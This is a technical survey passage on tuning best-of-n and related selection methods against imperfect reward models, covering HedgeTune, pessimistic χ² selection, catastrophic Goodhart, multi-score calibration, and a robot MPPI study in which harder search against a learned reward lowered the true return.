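Soft best-of-n has two settings, the number of candidates n and the temperature λ. The earlier bound from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* guarantees that, for scores between 0 and 1, the method stays within 0.1 nats of the ideal reweighted policy q* with λ as low as 0.29 for 80 candidates, or 0.17 for 1,000. The bound doesn't protect against a bad proxy, because it ensures only that the method follows the proxy score as intended.

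Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson has a single setting, μ. It draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one reply, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. The chance that the winner's percentile is below u is

u · exp(−μ(1 − u)),

where the factor u comes from the guaranteed reply and the exponential from averaging uᵏ over the Poisson count k. Differentiating gives the density (1 + μu) · exp(−μ(1 − u)). For uniform scores, q* has a density proportional to exp(u/λ), so μ plays roughly the role of 1/λ. The remaining factor 1 + μu varies little near the top of the ranking, where most of the probability lies, which is why the two policies differ so little in KL divergence. Matching q* at λ = 0.074 takes about 13 or 14 replies on average.

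This close match applies to percentiles. Best-of-Poisson still returns the top-scoring candidate, so like best-of-n it ignores the gaps between raw scores.

### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, needs a set of replies from the base policy that each have both a proxy score and a true reward. The true reward could come from a larger reward model that is too expensive to run on every request, or from a language model acting as judge. For best-of-n, the algorithm works as follows:

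1. Rank the replies by proxy score and convert the ranks to percentiles.
2. Use the labelled replies to estimate the slope of f(n), which has the same sign as the integral of t(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1.
3. Find the n at which the slope is zero, by bisection or a similar method.
4. Round n to a whole number.

The factor 1 + n log u is negative below the percentile exp(−1/n) and positive above it. Raising n a little therefore moves probability from replies below that percentile to replies above it, and when n is at the threshold, the gains and losses in true reward cancel. In the toy example, the slope is zero at n = √156 ≈ 12.5. For Best-of-Poisson, HedgeTune solves the corresponding equation for μ. For soft best-of-n, it simulates many batches to estimate the covariance. Khalaf and colleagues warn that this version can be numerically unstable and that their theorem doesn't cover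 it.

The slope of f(n) can also be zero at a minimum. The labelled replies are enough to estimate f(n) at every n, so it is safer to compute the whole curve and choose the n where it is highest.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested hedging on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, written by a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They treated one reward model's scores as the true reward and made a proxy by reversing the order of the top 5% to 20% of scores. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10% better than best-of-n from around n = 50 onwards. The test is artificial because the proxy matched the true reward everywhere else.

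They also trained 44-million-parameter reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label noise, following the design of Coste and colleagues, and then scored 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. The rise and fall in true reward was clearest with noisy labels and little training data. With a tuned λ, soft best-of-n matched the peak of best-of-n and stayed almost level as n grew. With some proxies the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1. In other runs it stayed flat or fell and then rose at large n, so a user who stopped at the first decline would have missed the later rise.

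### How much scoring errors can cost

A user might also want to know how large the loss can be, given the reward model's average error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this loss as regret, the average true reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the selection method. Their bound uses three quantities:

- ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on replies from the base policy.
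- C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how rare the comparison policy's replies are under the base policy. If the comparison policy always gives one reply, and the base policy gives it one time in 100, C is 100.
- R is the highest possible reward.

Up to a constant factor, the regret of best-of-n is at most

R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √n · ε,

provided n is large enough compared with C. The left-hand term is the risk of never drawing a good reply, which shrinks as n grows. The term √n · ε is the risk of picking a reply that the scorer overrates. Best-of-n can return a reply only if it draws it, so it multiplies any reply's probability by at most n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the winners is then at most √n times ε.

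With C = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring the constants and the logarithm, the sum reaches its minimum of 0.19 at about n = 160 and rises to 0.41 at n = 1,600. Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection method can guarantee regret below a quarter of √C · ε, which is 0.008 here.

The √n term is unavoidable, because for each n one can construct a problem in which best-of-n has a regret of about √n · ε. These problems contain replies that the base policy rarely writes and the reward model badly overrates. For a simpler example, suppose one reply in 1,000 is worth 0 but scores 1, and every other reply is worth 0.9 and scores 0.9. The reward model is right on 99.9% of replies, and ε is only 0.03. The reply that best-of-n chooses is worth 0.89 on average at n = 10, 0.33 at n = 1,000, and about 0.006 at n = 5,000.

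The regret in this example can't exceed 0.9, however large n gets. The √n lower bound applies to the worst problem for each n, and that problem changes with n, so the bound doesn't show how regret varies with n for any particular reward model.

### A pessimistic selection rule

In best-of-n, n determines both how many good replies are available and how strongly the method exploits the scorer's errors. Huang and colleagues separate these roles with a method they call inference-time pessimism. Its objective penalises the χ² divergence (chi-squared) instead of the KL divergence. The χ² divergence grows with the square of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, so it punishes large increases in the probability of rare replies much more. A number β sets the strength of the penalty:

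1. Draw n replies and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, s − c)/β over the replies, where s is a reply's score, equals 1.
3. Go through the replies in turn and accept each one with probability max(0, s − c)/(R − c).
4. Return the first reply accepted. If there is none, return an ordinary reply.

A reply's weight therefore rises linearly with its score, whereas in soft best-of-n it rises exponentially. For the four scores of 0, 1, 2 and 2.2 used earlier, β = 1 gives weights of 0, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45, close to those of soft best-of-n at λ = 1. The two methods differ much more when one score is an outlier. If 999 replies score 0 and one scores 10, soft best-of-n at λ = 1 picks the outlier 96% of the time, while the pessimistic method at β = 1 picks it only 1.1% of the time.

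Drawing more replies brings the result closer to a target that β alone determines. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β, the regret stays below a fixed bound once n is large enough. With the best β, roughly ε/√C, this bound matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant. Best-of-n can't always match that minimum, even with the best n, because its regret can shrink as slowly as ε^(2/3). But a user rarely knows ε or C, and so has to tune β.

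Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, MATH, and the maths and chemistry questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base policy, the small open model Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples, and the pessimistic method used the best β for each case.

| Benchmark and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (7B) |
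|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours it, since the researchers tuned β and left n at 8,192. They suspect that right-or-wrong answers are an easy case for best-of-n, because in their theory it is nearly optimal there when n is well chosen. Tasks with finer grades of quality, such as whole proofs graded for correctness, might show a larger difference between the methods.

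### When a KL limit gives no protection

Many users limit selection by capping the KL divergence from the base policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail completely when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−ax) with a > 0.

If the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a high score x to b/x, for a chosen constant b. This raises the average score by roughly b or more, because the policy scores above x with probability b/x. The KL divergence is about (b/x) · log(1/P), where P is the base policy's probability of scoring above x. With a heavy tail, log(1/P)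 grows more slowly than x, so the KL divergence goes to zero as x increases.

Suppose the chance of scoring above x is 1/x³ and b = 1.

| Score threshold x | Rise in average proxy score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 |

If the extreme scores come from errors, the replies that receive them are no better than average, so the proxy score has risen by 1.5 while the true reward has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They prove only that policies with this outcome exist, so training with a KL penalty may not find one.

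They also study threshold selection, which keeps only replies whose proxy score exceeds some value. Best-of-n is similar, since its winner usually comes from around the top 1/n of the ranking. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward does, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true reward to that of the base policy. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the true reward instead keeps rising without limit, as it did with normal noise in the earlier analysis of Gao and colleagues' experiment.

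Even light-tailed errors can limit the gain from stronger selection if they depend on the true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Replies with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and the rest are scored without error. The scorer is unbiased at every quality level, yet nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre replies with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average true reward of the selected replies tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. It actually levels off at 1, because the highest-scoring replies tend to come from the upper end of the noisy range.

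To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 replies from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Putting the best sequence they found into 1% of replies would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results suggest light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. If the tails are light, the declines that Gao and colleagues measured probably come from errors that depend on quality, like the wider spread of scores among wrong maths answers. Capping the scores at a fixed value removes heavy tails but doesn't remove these errors.

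### Calibrating several scores at once

The methods so far adjust how strongly to follow one score. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tune the weights of several scores together. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", meaning a policy proportional to a product of models, each raised to its own power. A score can come from a reward model, or it can be the log-probability that a language model assigns to the reply. The calibration works like this:

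1. Draw n candidates for each calibration prompt.
2. Record every score and the true reward of each candidate.
3. Start with all weights equal to 1 and compute the soft best-of-n probabilities from the weighted sum of scores, corrected for the fact that the candidates already come from the base policy.
4. Calculate the average true reward under those probabilities.
5. Change the weights in the direction that raises this average, and repeat.

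Step 5 can follow a gradient because soft selection's probabilities change smoothly with the weights. Tuning only one reward model's weight, and keeping it nonnegative, is essentially HedgeTune.

The scorer's weight can also be negative. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark with images, Wang and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter model with an artificial scorer of adjustable accuracy. Sampling from the model alone gave the right answer 63.4% of the time. When the scorer's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight. A scorer that is wrong more often than chance is evidence against the answers it prefers, and the version that allowed negative weights did better than one that could only ignore the scorer.

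The maths test used the log-probabilities of four small language models as the scores. Calibration used 200 GSM8K problems, and testing used the other 1,119. The table reports accuracy averaged over n from 20 to 200.

| Model writing the answers | One sample | Strongest best-of-n variant | Calibrated scores, top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
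| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration beat the strongest uncalibrated variant by 1 to 3 points for the three weaker models and gave no improvement for Phi-3.5-mini. Much of the weaker models' gain probably comes from Phi-3.5-mini, whose score generally got the largest weight.

Adding more scorers helps less when they make the same mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' simplified model of a yes-or-no question, four independent scorers that are each right 84% of the time are right 98% of the time together. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, four scorers together are right 90% of the time, and adding more never raises that above 92%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small. They used a single desktop graphics processor and tested only maths and question answering.

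### Where the labels have to come from

All these ways of choosing n, λ, β or a set of weights need some true rewards. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule for maths problems avoids labels only by assuming that the higher-scoring group of answers is correct.

The labels have to cover the replies that selection will actually pick. The winner of best-of-1,000 has a 63% chance of coming from the top 0.1% of the proxy ranking, but 200 randomly chosen replies contain on average only 0.2 replies from that range, so labelling them would give almost no evidence about whether n = 1,000 is too high. Running best-of-1,000 on 200 prompts and labelling the winners is better. Even then, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a calibration set this small can reveal a large drop in accuracy but may not separate two settings that differ by a point or two.

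They also have to come from the same kind of prompts and the same base policy. With the same reward model and base policy, Yano and colleagues found the crossover point at an n about 200 times larger on MATH than on GSM8K. A user who tuned n on the harder MATH problems could therefore go far past the safe range on GSM8K. A new version of the language model also changes which replies rank highest, so the old setting needs checking again.

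Finally, when the "true" reward comes from a larger reward model or a language model acting as judge, tuning finds the sample count and temperature that score best under that model, so it won't correct for errors the model shares with the proxy. Human checks or verifiable answers avoid this problem, but they are expensive or unavailable for the open-ended requests where people most often use reward models.

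## A robot planner that searches against a reward learned from human preferences

A user of best-of-n has to check the reward model on the replies that selection will pick. Likewise, a reward model that scores a robot's plans has to be checked on the plans the planner will pick, and the planner picks again at every control step. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, ran MPPI against reward models trained on comparisons and found that lowering the temperature often left the robot doing worse than the policy the search started from. The paper is an unreviewed preprint. Bakshi and Bose state that they used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to search the literature, write and run the code and draft the text, and that they reviewed the content themselves.

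### The planner, the scorers and the tasks

The base policy is a cloned policy, a small neural network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each control step, the planner simulates it for 20 steps and runs an ordinary MPPI search around the resulting plan. The planner makes 256 copies of the plan, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 to every command in each copy, clips the commands to the allowed range, and scores each copy by its total learned reward over the 20 steps.

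The search restarts from the cloned policy at every step, so it cannot drift far through many small updates as standard MPPI can. Bakshi and Bose used the true physics simulator as the dynamics model, which rules out errors in predicting motion. They also ran the planner with the true reward in place of the learned one, to separate the harm caused by the learned reward from any weakness in the planner.

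The learned scorer is a network with two hidden layers that gives each state and action a reward. It learns from pairs of recorded segments, using the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the summed rewards of each segment into a predicted preference. If the labeller couldn't tell which segment was better, training pushes that prediction towards 50%.

Two of the tasks are HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure with two legs, and Hopper, which has one. Each has 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons, which match the ranking by true reward on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. In the other tasks, a simulated robot arm has to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. Most labels for the arm came from a program that picked the better segment with some noise and was right on 86–88% of pairs. The two authors also labelled clips of the drawer and plate tasks, without knowing the true returns.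 On the first 300 drawer pairs, one author marked 18% as too close to call and chose the better clip in 97.6% of the rest.

### True return under gentle and hard search

The table gives the average true return and, for the arm, the number of successful runs in brackets. Gentle search uses λ = 3, and hard search uses λ = 0.01, which puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring plan.

| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
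|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
| Learned scorer, gentle | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Learned scorer, hard | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Perfect scorer, hard | 1,010 | 373 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |

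Harder search lowered the true return in every column with a learned scorer. With human labels, the arm never opened the drawer in 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it every time. With the perfect scorer, hard search beat the cloned policy on HalfCheetah and both arm tasks, so the learned scorer caused the losses there.

The Hopper result is less clear because the perfect scorer also did worse under hard search, falling from 559 to 373, so part of the loss comes from the planner. On HalfCheetah, the drop from 480 to 262 is well outside the noise, but the cloned policy's score of 412 has a standard error of 114, so ten runs don't establish that hard search did worse than the cloned policy.

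Search can help. On the window task, hard search raised the return from 295 with equal weights to between 375 and 392, although the cloned policy alone already reached 372. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search also helped on the drawer task, scoring 948 and succeeding every time. On the plate task, 2,000 labels weren't enough, and the return fell from 977 to 319 as search hardened.

Bakshi and Bose repeated the HalfCheetah and drawer experiments with horizons of 10 and 40 steps and with half and double the noise. Hard search did worse than gentle search in all but one case, HalfCheetah with half the noise. With double the noise on the drawer, equal weights still succeeded in all ten runs, but even gentle search failed in all ten. When the cost function is correct, wider noise can help a search that starts from a bad plan find the right low-cost region. Here the cost is learned, and wider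 noise takes the search further from anything the labels covered.

### Why the drawer stayed shut

The human labels were more accurate than the synthetic ones, so the failure doesn't come from careless labelling. Bakshi and Bose traced it to the 55 pairs that the labeller had marked as too close to call. They retrained the scorer on altered versions of the same 300 pairs and ran hard search again:

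| Training labels | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 pairs in their true order | 640 | 6 of 10 |
| 55 random pairs dropped, the rest in true order | 672 | 6 of 10 |
| 55 close pairs dropped, the rest in true order | 233 | never |
| 55 close pairs kept as ties, the rest in true order | 268 | never |

Dropping 55 random pairs did no harm, but losing the order of the 55 close pairs did. The close pairs include half of the 63 pairs in which neither clip shows the drawer opening. Such pairs could have taught the scorer that reaching the handle is better than stopping short of it. A linear fit to the scorers' outputs supports this explanation. The weight on the distance between hand and handle was only −0.16 for the scorer trained on human labels, compared with −0.40 to −0.49 for the scorers trained on synthetic labels. When the planner searched hard, the arm pulled about 10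 centimetres short of the handle.

A person who sees two failed attempts may reasonably say that neither is better. But the planner has to choose among many such attempts, and the labels contain almost no information about which to choose.

On the plate task, hard search with 300 human labels from one author kept a return of 1,066 and succeeded in all ten runs, compared with 499 and eight successes with synthetic labels on the same pairs. With 500 labels from both authors, the return fell to 681 and the number of successes to six. Two labellers and two tasks are too few to say whether human or synthetic labels are safer in general.

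### The distance from equal weights

MPPI's weights on the 256 sampled plans have a KL divergence from equal weights, which can't exceed log 256, or 5.5 nats. Bakshi and Bose plotted the true return against d, the square root of this divergence, and fitted

gain over equal weights = a·d − b·d²,

the form that Gao and colleagues had fitted to best-of-n. R² was between 0.79 and 0.99 on each task. That is an easy test to pass, because the curve has two free parameters and each task supplied only 7 to 11 points.

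A harder test is whether the curve also predicts results for a different weighting rule. The χ² rule uses the same weights as the pessimistic selection method for language models, proportional to max(0, score − c) for a cutoff c. In control, these weights go back to 2021, when *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence* (Wang, So and colleagues) defined a family of rules with a shape parameter r. A plan with cost J below a threshold γ gets weight (1 − J/γ)^(1/(r − 1)), and any other plan gets zero. At r = 2 the weights are linear. As r grows, they approach the equal elite weights of the cross-entropy method, and as r approaches 1 (with γ adjusted to match), they approach MPPI's exponential weights.

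Bakshi and Bose fitted the curve to the exponential weights alone and used it to predict the returns under χ² weights. The average error was 22% to 29% of the spread in those returns on the arm tasks, 38% on HalfCheetah and 57% on Hopper. The two rules gave roughly the same results at the same distance, so much of the benefit of χ² weights at a fixed λ comes from moving less. On the drawer task at λ = 0.01, χ² weights did no better than exponential weights, with a return of 480 against 504.

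The return peaked near d = 1.2 on HalfCheetah and 1.0 on Hopper, roughly the distances reached by spreading the weight evenly over the best 61 and the best 94 of the 256 plans. On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, the return fell from the start. On the drawer task, the initial slope a rose from −507 with 200 labels to −250 with 500 and +99 with 2,000, crossing zero at around 1,200 labels. On the plate task, the slope was about the same with 500 labels (−342) as with 2,000 (−360), so a user can't infer from the drawer task how many labels another task needs.

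### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Engineers usually check a reward model by holding back some comparisons and counting how many it predicts correctly. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) had already shown that engineers can miss a bad learned reward if they evaluate only the policies trained alongside it, because the same reward may fail to train a new policy from scratch. MPPI poses a similar problem because it compares 256 slightly different plans from one state, and those plans may look nothing like the recorded segments.

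For small d, a short expansion gives the gain in true return from selecting among the proposals as

√2 · ρ · (spread of true return over the proposals) · d,

where ρ is the correlation between the learned and true returns of the planner's own proposals. Held-out accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. Bakshi and Bose measured ρ along episodes of the cloned policy. The last two columns are in units of the proposals' spread in true return.

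| Setting | Held-out accuracy | ρ on the planner's proposals | Gain from hard selection | Cost of the added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 1.59 |
| Hopper | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 0.97 | −0.17 | −0.16 | 0.91 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 2.16 |
| Window, 500 synthetic | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

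The scorer with the best held-out accuracy, trained on human labels for the drawer, ranked the planner's proposals slightly worse than chance. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores had almost no correlation with the proposals' true returns.

The last column shows why hard search did badly on the plate task and well on the window task, even though the two scorers rank proposals about equally well. Hard search executes one noisy copy of the cloned plan, so selection first has to make up for the loss from the noise. On the window task that loss is 0.33 and selection gains 0.98, while on the plate task the loss is 2.16 and selection gains 0.85. This comparison doesn't fully predict performance either. With 2,000 labels on the drawer task, selection gained 0.43 against a loss of 0.91, yet hard search beat the cloned policy over whole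 episodes.

The harm done by noise also explains why averaging plans can beat drawing a single one. Averaging cancels part of the noise that a single plan keeps, as it did for the car on the empty road. Drawing one plan with probability proportional to its weight, as the pessimistic method for language models draws one reply, did worse than averaging on the drawer task and on HalfCheetah, where it scored between 167 and 265.

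### Replanning doesn't correct the scorer

Replanning makes up for errors in the predicted motion because the robot observes its new state. It does not make up for a wrong reward, because the robot does not observe its true reward and scores the next set of plans with the same learned one.

Replanning can make the scorer less reliable by taking the robot to unfamiliar states. With 500 labels on the drawer task, the five scorers' average score correlated at 0.10 with the true return of proposals along the cloned policy's route, but at −0.11 in the states that hard search visited. On the plate task the correlation fell from 0.45 to −0.07, while on the window task it stayed positive, at 0.22. A check along the cloned policy's route can therefore make the scorer look reliable even though the planner will soon leave that route.

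Bakshi and Bose found that intensive search failed in two ways. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the scorer's estimate of the executed episode rose from 56 to 674 while the true return fell. The arm had stopped in a corner of the workspace that the scorer rated highly but the recorded data never covered. On the plate task, and on the drawer task with human labels, both the true return and the scorer's estimate fell. Each plan scored well when the planner chose it, but the planner kept changing course and the arm never earned the predicted reward.

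The paper also splits each episode's return into separate terms for selection, noise, averaging and the short horizon. On the plate task, the selection terms added a total of 113 to the return, while the horizon terms subtracted 497. The chosen plans looked good over 20 steps, but following them for one step left the robot worse off in the long run.

### How far a wrong scorer can mislead the planner

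The selection terms have a simple worst case. Suppose all plans start with equal shares and the planner multiplies plan i's share by wᵢ, where the wᵢ average 1 and wᵢ = 0 drops the plan. Let Rᵢ be the plan's true return, Sᵢ its score, and eᵢ = Sᵢ − Rᵢ the scorer's error.

Moving from equal weights to the weights wᵢ changes the average score by the average of (wᵢ − 1)Sᵢ, which is the gain the scorer reports. The true gain is the average of (wᵢ − 1)Rᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives

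reported gain − true gain = average of (wᵢ − 1)·eᵢ = average of (wᵢ − 1)·(eᵢ − ē),

where ē is the average error. Subtracting ē changes nothing, because the numbers wᵢ − 1 average zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most

m · σ, with m = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²) and σ = the standard deviation of the errors over the proposals.

The reported gain therefore exceeds the true gain by at most mσ, where m is the distance moved and σ is the spread of the scorer's errors. The excess equals mσ when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight, so no smaller bound holds in general.

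The distance m is 0 when all plans have equal weight, 1 when the best half share the weight evenly, and about 16 when one plan out of 256 has all of it. Its square, m², is one less than the number of plans divided by the effective sample size.

Huang and colleagues' earlier bound for language models has the same structure but uses √(1 + m²) in place of m and the average size of the errors in place of their spread, so it allows for a loss even when selection changes nothing. An error that raises every plan's score equally adds nothing to the new bound, which is right because such an error doesn't change the weights.

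### A temperature for the worst case

If the error spread is σ, the planner can guarantee a gain of only

reported gain − σ · m.

For any given distance m, χ² weights achieve the highest reported gain. Along the path of χ² weights, moving slightly further adds λm to the reported gain per unit of distance, and it adds σ to the possible loss. The best stopping point is therefore where

λ · m = σ.

The planner can check this condition from its own weights. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no choice of weights guarantees a positive gain, so the planner should keep equal weights.

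For the four scores of 0, 1, 2 and 2.2 used earlier, the average is 1.3 and the spread is 0.88. If the error spread is 0.5, the rule gives λ = 0.495 and puts weights of 0.45 and 0.55 on the top two scores. The reported gain is 0.81, of which 0.31 is guaranteed. With best-of-4, the reported gain is 0.90, but only 0.03 is guaranteed.

The guarantee of hard search gets worse as the number of samples N grows. It equals the top score's lead over the average minus σ√(N − 1), and for normally distributed scores the lead grows only like √(2 log N). With a score spread of 1 and σ = 0.5, the guarantee is about +0.16 for 4 samples, −0.17 for 16 and −5.2 for 256. A real planner need not lose this much, because the worst case assumes that the scorer's entire error falls on whichever plan ranks first.

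χ² weights fit this problem because the bound assumes only a known error spread. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, had made a related argument about training language models. With a KL penalty of strength β and rewards between 0 and R, the best policy can multiply a reply's probability by as much as exp(R/β). With an added χ² penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. At R/β = 10 the two limits are about 22,000 and 11. Exponential weights would have a matching guarantee if the scorer's errors had light tails, but Kwa and colleagues showed how a KL limit fails when the tails are heavy.

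### Calibrating from 100 ranked pairs

The planner needs a value for σ, but disagreement among scorers is a poor estimate of it because scorers trained on the same labels make the same mistakes. The true error spread was 1.0 to 2.8 times the disagreement among the five scorers, and the largest ratio came from the human labels.

Bakshi and Bose instead estimated σ from comparisons of the planner's own proposals:

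1. Draw 100 pairs of proposals from states along the cloned policy's episodes.
2. Rank each pair by true return.
3. Find c, the share of pairs that the scorer puts in the right order.
4. Convert it to a correlation, ρ̂ = sin(π(c − ½)), which is the exact relation for jointly normal returns.
5. At every state, set σ to the spread of the scores times √(1 − ρ̂²), and solve λm = σ. If ρ̂ is zero or negative, don't search.

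The last step avoids the problem that comparisons don't determine the scale of the scores. If the returns are rescaled to match the scores as closely as possible, the rule can guarantee some gain whenever the correlation is positive, but it doesn't guarantee how large the gain is.

A hundred pairs give only a rough estimate. If the scorer orders 60 of them correctly, ρ̂ is 0.31, and the range within one standard error is 0.16 to 0.45. The authors therefore drew five separate sets of pairs for each task, using start states that did not appear in the evaluation.

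| Setting | Cloned policy alone | Hard search | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 412 | 262 | 357 |
| Hopper | 502 | 356 | 539 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 504 | 840 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 216 | 852 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 436 | 959 |
| Window, 500 synthetic | 372 | 392 | 309–318 |

The calibrated rule succeeded in all 50 runs in each of the drawer and plate settings, and with human labels on the drawer it correctly turned search off. But it did worse than the cloned policy alone in five of the six settings, and the difference on the sixth, Hopper, is close to the noise. Even with search off, the planner executes an average of clipped noisy plans, which differs slightly from the cloned policy's own command. A user with these scorers would usually have lost nothing by switching the planner off. The rule limits the harm from a poor scorer, but it gives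 up the gains that search offers on the window task.

The guarantee applies only if the σ used is at least the true spread at each state the robot visits. A single estimate pooled over many states can't ensure this, and the true correlation was lower than the pooled correlation in 19% to 59% of the tested states. The guarantee also covers only the selection terms in the episode's return.

### When the labeller and the scorer share a bias

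A real robot has no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the 100 pairs. Bakshi and Bose tried this on the drawer task with the scorer trained on one author's labels. When that author ranked the pairs, ρ̂ was 0.63, but ranking by true return gave −0.29. The rule set the search temperature too low, and the arm opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked the pairs, ρ̂ was 0.16, the planner barely searched, and all ten runs succeeded.

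The scorer had learned the first author's judgements, including the oversights, so the first author's own checks mostly agreed with it. Both authors also marked about 70% of these pairs as ties, too close to call, and the scorer looked better on the easy pairs that remained. Correcting for the ties lowered the first author's ρ̂ to 0.36, and all ten runs then succeeded.

Because 70% of the pairs were ties, each estimate is based on only about 30 decided pairs, so some of the difference between the two authors could be chance. The gap between 0.63 and −0.29 is harder to attribute to chance.

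### Stronger search and better labels

Other remedies worked only in some settings. Scoring each plan by the average of the five scorers minus one standard deviation raised the return on the drawer task under hard search from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. With human labels, the same method scored 261 and opened the drawer once. This would be expected if the scorers disagree about unfamiliar states but share the labeller's blind spots. Setting λ to half the scorers' disagreement at each step gave the best result among the learned scorers on HalfCheetah (521) and tied for the best on Hopper (569), but it opened the drawer in only 7 of 10 runs with synthetic labels.

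A stronger planner gave worse results when the reward was learned. *UBP2* (2026) describes a planner that favours plans whose reward is uncertain, so that the robot gathers informative experience while learning. Bakshi and Bose borrowed the idea for a cross-entropy planner that added one standard deviation to the average score. With a perfect scorer, it was the strongest planner they tested, reaching 1,244 on HalfCheetah. With learned scorers, it never succeeded on the plate task and opened the drawer in 2 of 10 runs. Removing the uncertainty bonus hardly helped on the plate task, so the stronger search probably contributed more to the failure than the bonus did.

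The most effective remedy was to collect labels on behaviour the planner produces. The authors trained a first scorer on 250 drawer pairs, let MPPI plan against it for 20 episodes, and labelled 250 new pairs that included segments from those episodes. With the same total of 500 labels, hard search rose from 504 to 834, and the cautious average of five scorers reached 975, above the cloned policy's 898. They tried this only on the drawer and with the synthetic labeller, which always picks one of the two segments. A person comparing the planner's failed attempts would again face many pairs that look equally bad.

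## A robot policy that picks the best of N sampled actions

In the previous case, each candidate plan was a cloned policy's plan with random noise added. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can produce varied candidates by itself. It is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the apple on the plate", and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of commands for a robot arm. Many VLAs sample chunks at random, so the same images and instruction can lead to different movements.

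Best-of-N steering uses this randomness inside a control loop:

1. The VLA samples N chunks from the current images and the instruction.
2. A scorer, which roboticists call a verifier, rates each chunk.
3. The robot executes the chunk with the highest score, or its first few commands.
4. The robot takes new images and returns to step 1.

Steps 1 and 2 are best-of-n decoding with action chunks in place of replies, and the loop is model predictive control. Each decision starts again from the VLA's distribution because the method, unlike MPPI, doesn't average its candidates or carry a plan forward.

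### RoboMonkey

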